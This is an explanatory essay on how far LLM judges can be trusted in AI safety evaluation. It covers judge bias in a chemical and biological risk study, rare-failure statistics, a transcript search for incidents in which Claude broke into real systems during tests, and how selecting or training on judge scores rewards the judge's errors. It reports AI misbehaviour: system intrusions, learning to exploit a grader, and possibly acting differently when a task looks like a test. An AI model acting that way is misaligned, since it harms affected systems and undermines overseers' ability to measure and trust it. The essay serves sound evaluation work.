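*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 12 commercial models on chemical and biological risks. It measured how much hazardous knowledge each model has, how well the model resists repeated attempts to obtain dangerous help, and how usable its answers are when it complies. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, scored resistance and usability. Three experts independently scored 50 items for each of these two measures, without seeing the judge's scores or which model had written the text.

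| | Resistance | Usability of harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among experts (ICC) | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Rank correlation of judge and experts | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Judge's average difference from experts, out of 100 | +23.8 | +18.4 |

The judge ranked items fairly well but scored both dimensions too high. A high resistance score means a safer model, so the judge made models look safer on resistance and more dangerous on the other dimension.

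Subtracting 23.8 points from every resistance score wouldn't correct the scores. The judge's scores were 17 points too high on conversations it classified as safe, 31 on borderline ones and 40 on unsafe ones. After the subtraction, scores for the unsafe conversations would still be about 16 points too high, and those for the safe ones would be about 7 too low. The 40-point figure is a rough estimate because only eight conversations were in the unsafe group, but the error seems largest where it is most dangerous. Jin and colleagues use the judge only to rank models, not to measure absolute risk, and these results can't support more than that.

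### A failed dimension behind a high total

Averaging scores across dimensions lets a high score in one make up for a low score in another. This may be reasonable for a report on battery prices. But suppose a risk report scores 95 for structure, 92 for coverage, 95 for clarity, 90 for its description of the tests, and 20 for whether the evidence supports the conclusion. The average is 78, so with a pass mark of 70 the report passes even though its central argument fails.

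Jin and colleagues therefore publish a profile of scores instead of a total, which can hide differences between models. GPT-3.5-Turbo complied with every harmful request, and its answers scored 69.6 for usability. DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused 10.5% of the requests, but its answers to the rest scored 77.1. Multiplying the share of requests answered by the usability score gives almost the same result for both, 69.6 and 69.0. But someone who could bypass DeepSeek-V4-Pro's refusals would get more dangerous answers from it than from GPT-3.5-Turbo.

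A separate minimum for each critical dimension prevents high scores on other dimensions from offsetting a low score on that one, but it also rejects more good reports. If a good report has a 95% chance of passing each of five dimensions and the errors are independent, it has a 77% chance of passing all five. Minimums are therefore better limited to dimensions on which a failure would be unacceptable, with more judges or experts grading those dimensions. Halo is a particular risk here, because a good general impression can lift a critical score above its minimum.

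### Rare and severe failures

An average score is nearly useless for detecting rare failures. If a system scores 90 on each of 999 transcripts and 0 on one in which it helps with a serious attack, its average falls only from 90 to 89.9. Reliability coefficients barely reflect such a failure either, since they mostly describe how well the judge separates ordinary transcripts.

The right measure is the number of severe failures. If a test of n independently chosen tasks finds none, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. With 600 tasks, the limit is 0.5%. This assumes that the judge detects every failure. If it detects only some, the limit rises:

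highest plausible failure rate = 3 / (number of tasks × share of failures that the judge detects)

If the judge detects only half of all severe failures, the upper limit on their rate rises from 0.5% to 1%. A team can estimate the detection rate by planting severe failures in realistic transcripts. If the judge finds 57 of 60, its detection rate is at least about 88% with 95% confidence. Planted failures may be easier to notice than real ones, so some of the test failures should come from actual incidents.

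Even an accurate judge cannot find failures in transcripts it is not given. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives an example. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests. A fourth incident was in a set of transcripts that the collection method had missed.

Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. A filter for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. Finding all four is encouraging but weak evidence of a high detection rate. Even if the four had been a random sample of all incidents, a detection rate as low as 47% would remain plausible. They weren't, because all four occurred in evaluations built by the same outside company.

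False alarms also limit such searches. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless transcripts, a search of 9.2 million transcripts would produce about 92,000 false alarms for people or a more careful judge to check.

### Training and selecting on the judge's scores

All the evidence about a judge comes from texts that nobody selected by score. When a developer does select outputs by score, the judge's errors no longer average out. Suppose a developer writes ten equally good versions of a risk report, has one judge score them and publishes the version with the highest score. Because the versions are equally good, the winner is the one with the largest error in its favor. If the judge's errors were like those on Sunkavalli's essays, the winner's score would be about 110 points too high on average, on the 1,000-point scale. Judges that played no part in the selection should score the winner again,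 although they may share some of the first judge's errors.

Schwinn and colleagues found that a judge's errors can make an attack method look more effective than it is. One method they studied produces many answers and keeps any that the judge considers harmful. If the judge wrongly flags just 1% of harmless answers, 100 harmless answers have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. In one comparison, this method had the highest measured success rate, but it ranked last after they multiplied each method's rate by the share of its flagged answers that were really harmful.

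Training on a judge's scores goes further than selection, because the system can learn to produce whatever the judge mistakenly rewards. If a judge overrates confident reports, training will probably make reports more confident. The judge's earlier agreement with experts then no longer applies, because it was measured on different texts. Some of the attacks Schwinn and colleagues tested also adjust their requests step by step, but people didn't rate the later answers as consistently more harmful than the early ones.

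A developer that trains a model on one judge's scores should keep another judge and a set of tasks out of training, and have experts score a new sample afterwards. If the training judge's scores keep rising while the experts' scores don't, that is a warning sign. People who revise a risk report until a judge no longer flags problems should take the same precaution.

### What judges can contribute

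Despite these problems, some safety work is hardly possible without judges. A person spending one minute on each transcript would need more than 75 years of full-time work to read the 9.2 million transcripts that Claude reviewed. A judge can also apply one fixed policy to every system, while human graders differ. In Jin and colleagues' study, one of the three experts gave resistance scores that averaged about 11 points lower than the other two experts' scores.

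Judges are also cheap, but Chehbouni and colleagues say researchers should examine assumptions about their low cost and scalability. The cost of a judge includes the expert scores needed to validate it. For a single risk report, careful human review may be cheaper than validating a judge.

Human reviews have limits too. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review, but redacted nothing. A model with access to internal files could check more statements than reviewers who see only the report, but it isn't independent if it comes from the developer.

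Judges are most useful for finding material that people should read. If a judge flags a transcript and experts confirm a severe failure, the judge's general accuracy hardly matters, because anyone can inspect the failure. But if the judge flags nothing, concluding that the system is safe depends on how many failures the judge would have detected. A safety claim therefore needs much more evidence about the judge than a claim that the system has a problem.

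Suppose three judges review a system's transcripts on 600 tasks, and experts read everything that any judge flags but find no severe failures. The judges together also detected 57 of 60 planted failures. "System A is safe" would go far beyond this evidence. The following claim would not:

> Three named judges graded System A's transcripts on 600 tasks drawn at random from test set B, and experts confirmed no severe failures in the transcripts that any judge flagged. The same judges detected 57 of 60 severe failures that experts had planted in similar transcripts. If real failures are as easy to detect as the planted ones, we can be at least 90% confident that System A fails severely on fewer than about 0.6% of such tasks. The developer did not use these judges to train or select the system. The result applies only to the tested version and to tasks like those in test set B, and it assumes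 that the system behaves the same way whether or not a task looks like a test.
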